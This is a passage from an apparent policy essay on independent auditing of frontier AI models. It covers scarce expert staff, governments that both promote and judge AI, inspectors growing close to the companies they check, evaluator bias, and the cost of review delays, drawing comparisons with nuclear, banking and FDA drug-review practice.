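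Qualified people are scarce. Britain's institute has had a budget of about £66 million a year, less than OpenAI takes in on an average day, and its staff could earn far more at a laboratory. A common fund could pay better salaries than a ministry. But it would compete with the laboratories' safety teams for the same few hundred specialists, so safety work inside the companies might get slightly worse at first.

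### Governments have interests of their own

A government that judges AI may also buy it, tax it and want its military to have it first. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the government announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day. Its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and its new duties included guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

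Similar pressure shaped American policy in 2026. A draft order would have given the government 90 days to review frontier models before release. Trump delayed signing it after pushback from the industry, including Sacks, and the order he signed in June allowed 30 days, according to PPC Land (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the final version.

One remedy is to separate the officials who promote a technology from those who judge it. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated American nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974 and gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Foreign regulators can also help. Europe has fewer frontier developers to protect, so the European Commission has less reason to overlook faults in an American model, though perhaps more reason to exaggerate them. Neither remedy would do much about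 military models, which governments are likely to keep from outside judges.

### Inspectors who grow too close

An evaluator who works beside a company's staff for months may come to see problems as they do. The same risk exists in banking, where American regulators have long kept examiners at the largest banks. After the financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked the economist David Beim to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described a culture in which supervisors deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up.

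AI evaluators already feel a version of this pressure. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on Hugging Face and said that, apart from redactions, OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing they considered important. But they told readers they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after the next accident. Reuters found that this worry influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A legal right of entry would have removed that worry.

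Nuclear inspectors have that right. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors stationed at every American nuclear plant, and normally rotates them within seven years so that they stay objective. Its budget comes almost entirely from fees the industry must pay, but plant owners can't choose their inspectors. This arrangement is much closer to Amodei's picture of embedded evaluators than the current pilots are, except that a nuclear inspector works for an agency that can shut the plant.

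Evaluators may also be biased in the other direction. Sacks and other critics question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, although it takes no payment from developers. Under a lottery, a developer might draw METR one year and a team that Sacks trusts the next. If the two disagreed about the same saved model, the public would at least know which judgement to examine more closely.

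### What a delay costs

Every week of checking also postpones something useful. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's sales by 10%. At the pace of July to September, holding it back for a month would cost about $570 million. A month's review that removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of harm is then worth it if the harm would exceed $570 billion. Amodei fears damage in the hundreds of billions from a swarm of hacking agents, so at those odds the review roughly breaks even, and at 1 in 100 it is a bargain. (The company's loss also overstates society's, because most customers would keep using the old model or a rival's. A delayed medical discovery would push the other way.)

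Embedded evaluators could reduce the delay by working while the developer trains the model. Paying for more reviewers can also reduce it. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees that let it hire more reviewers, and review times roughly halved over the following decade. In return for the fees, the FDA accepted deadlines, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years.

Those deadlines may have made the reviews less reliable. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of their data. A common fund for AI auditors would face the same bargaining, because companies that must pay for a review will ask for a deadline. A reviewer who finds something strange on day 29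 of 30 will then have to decide quickly whether it matters.
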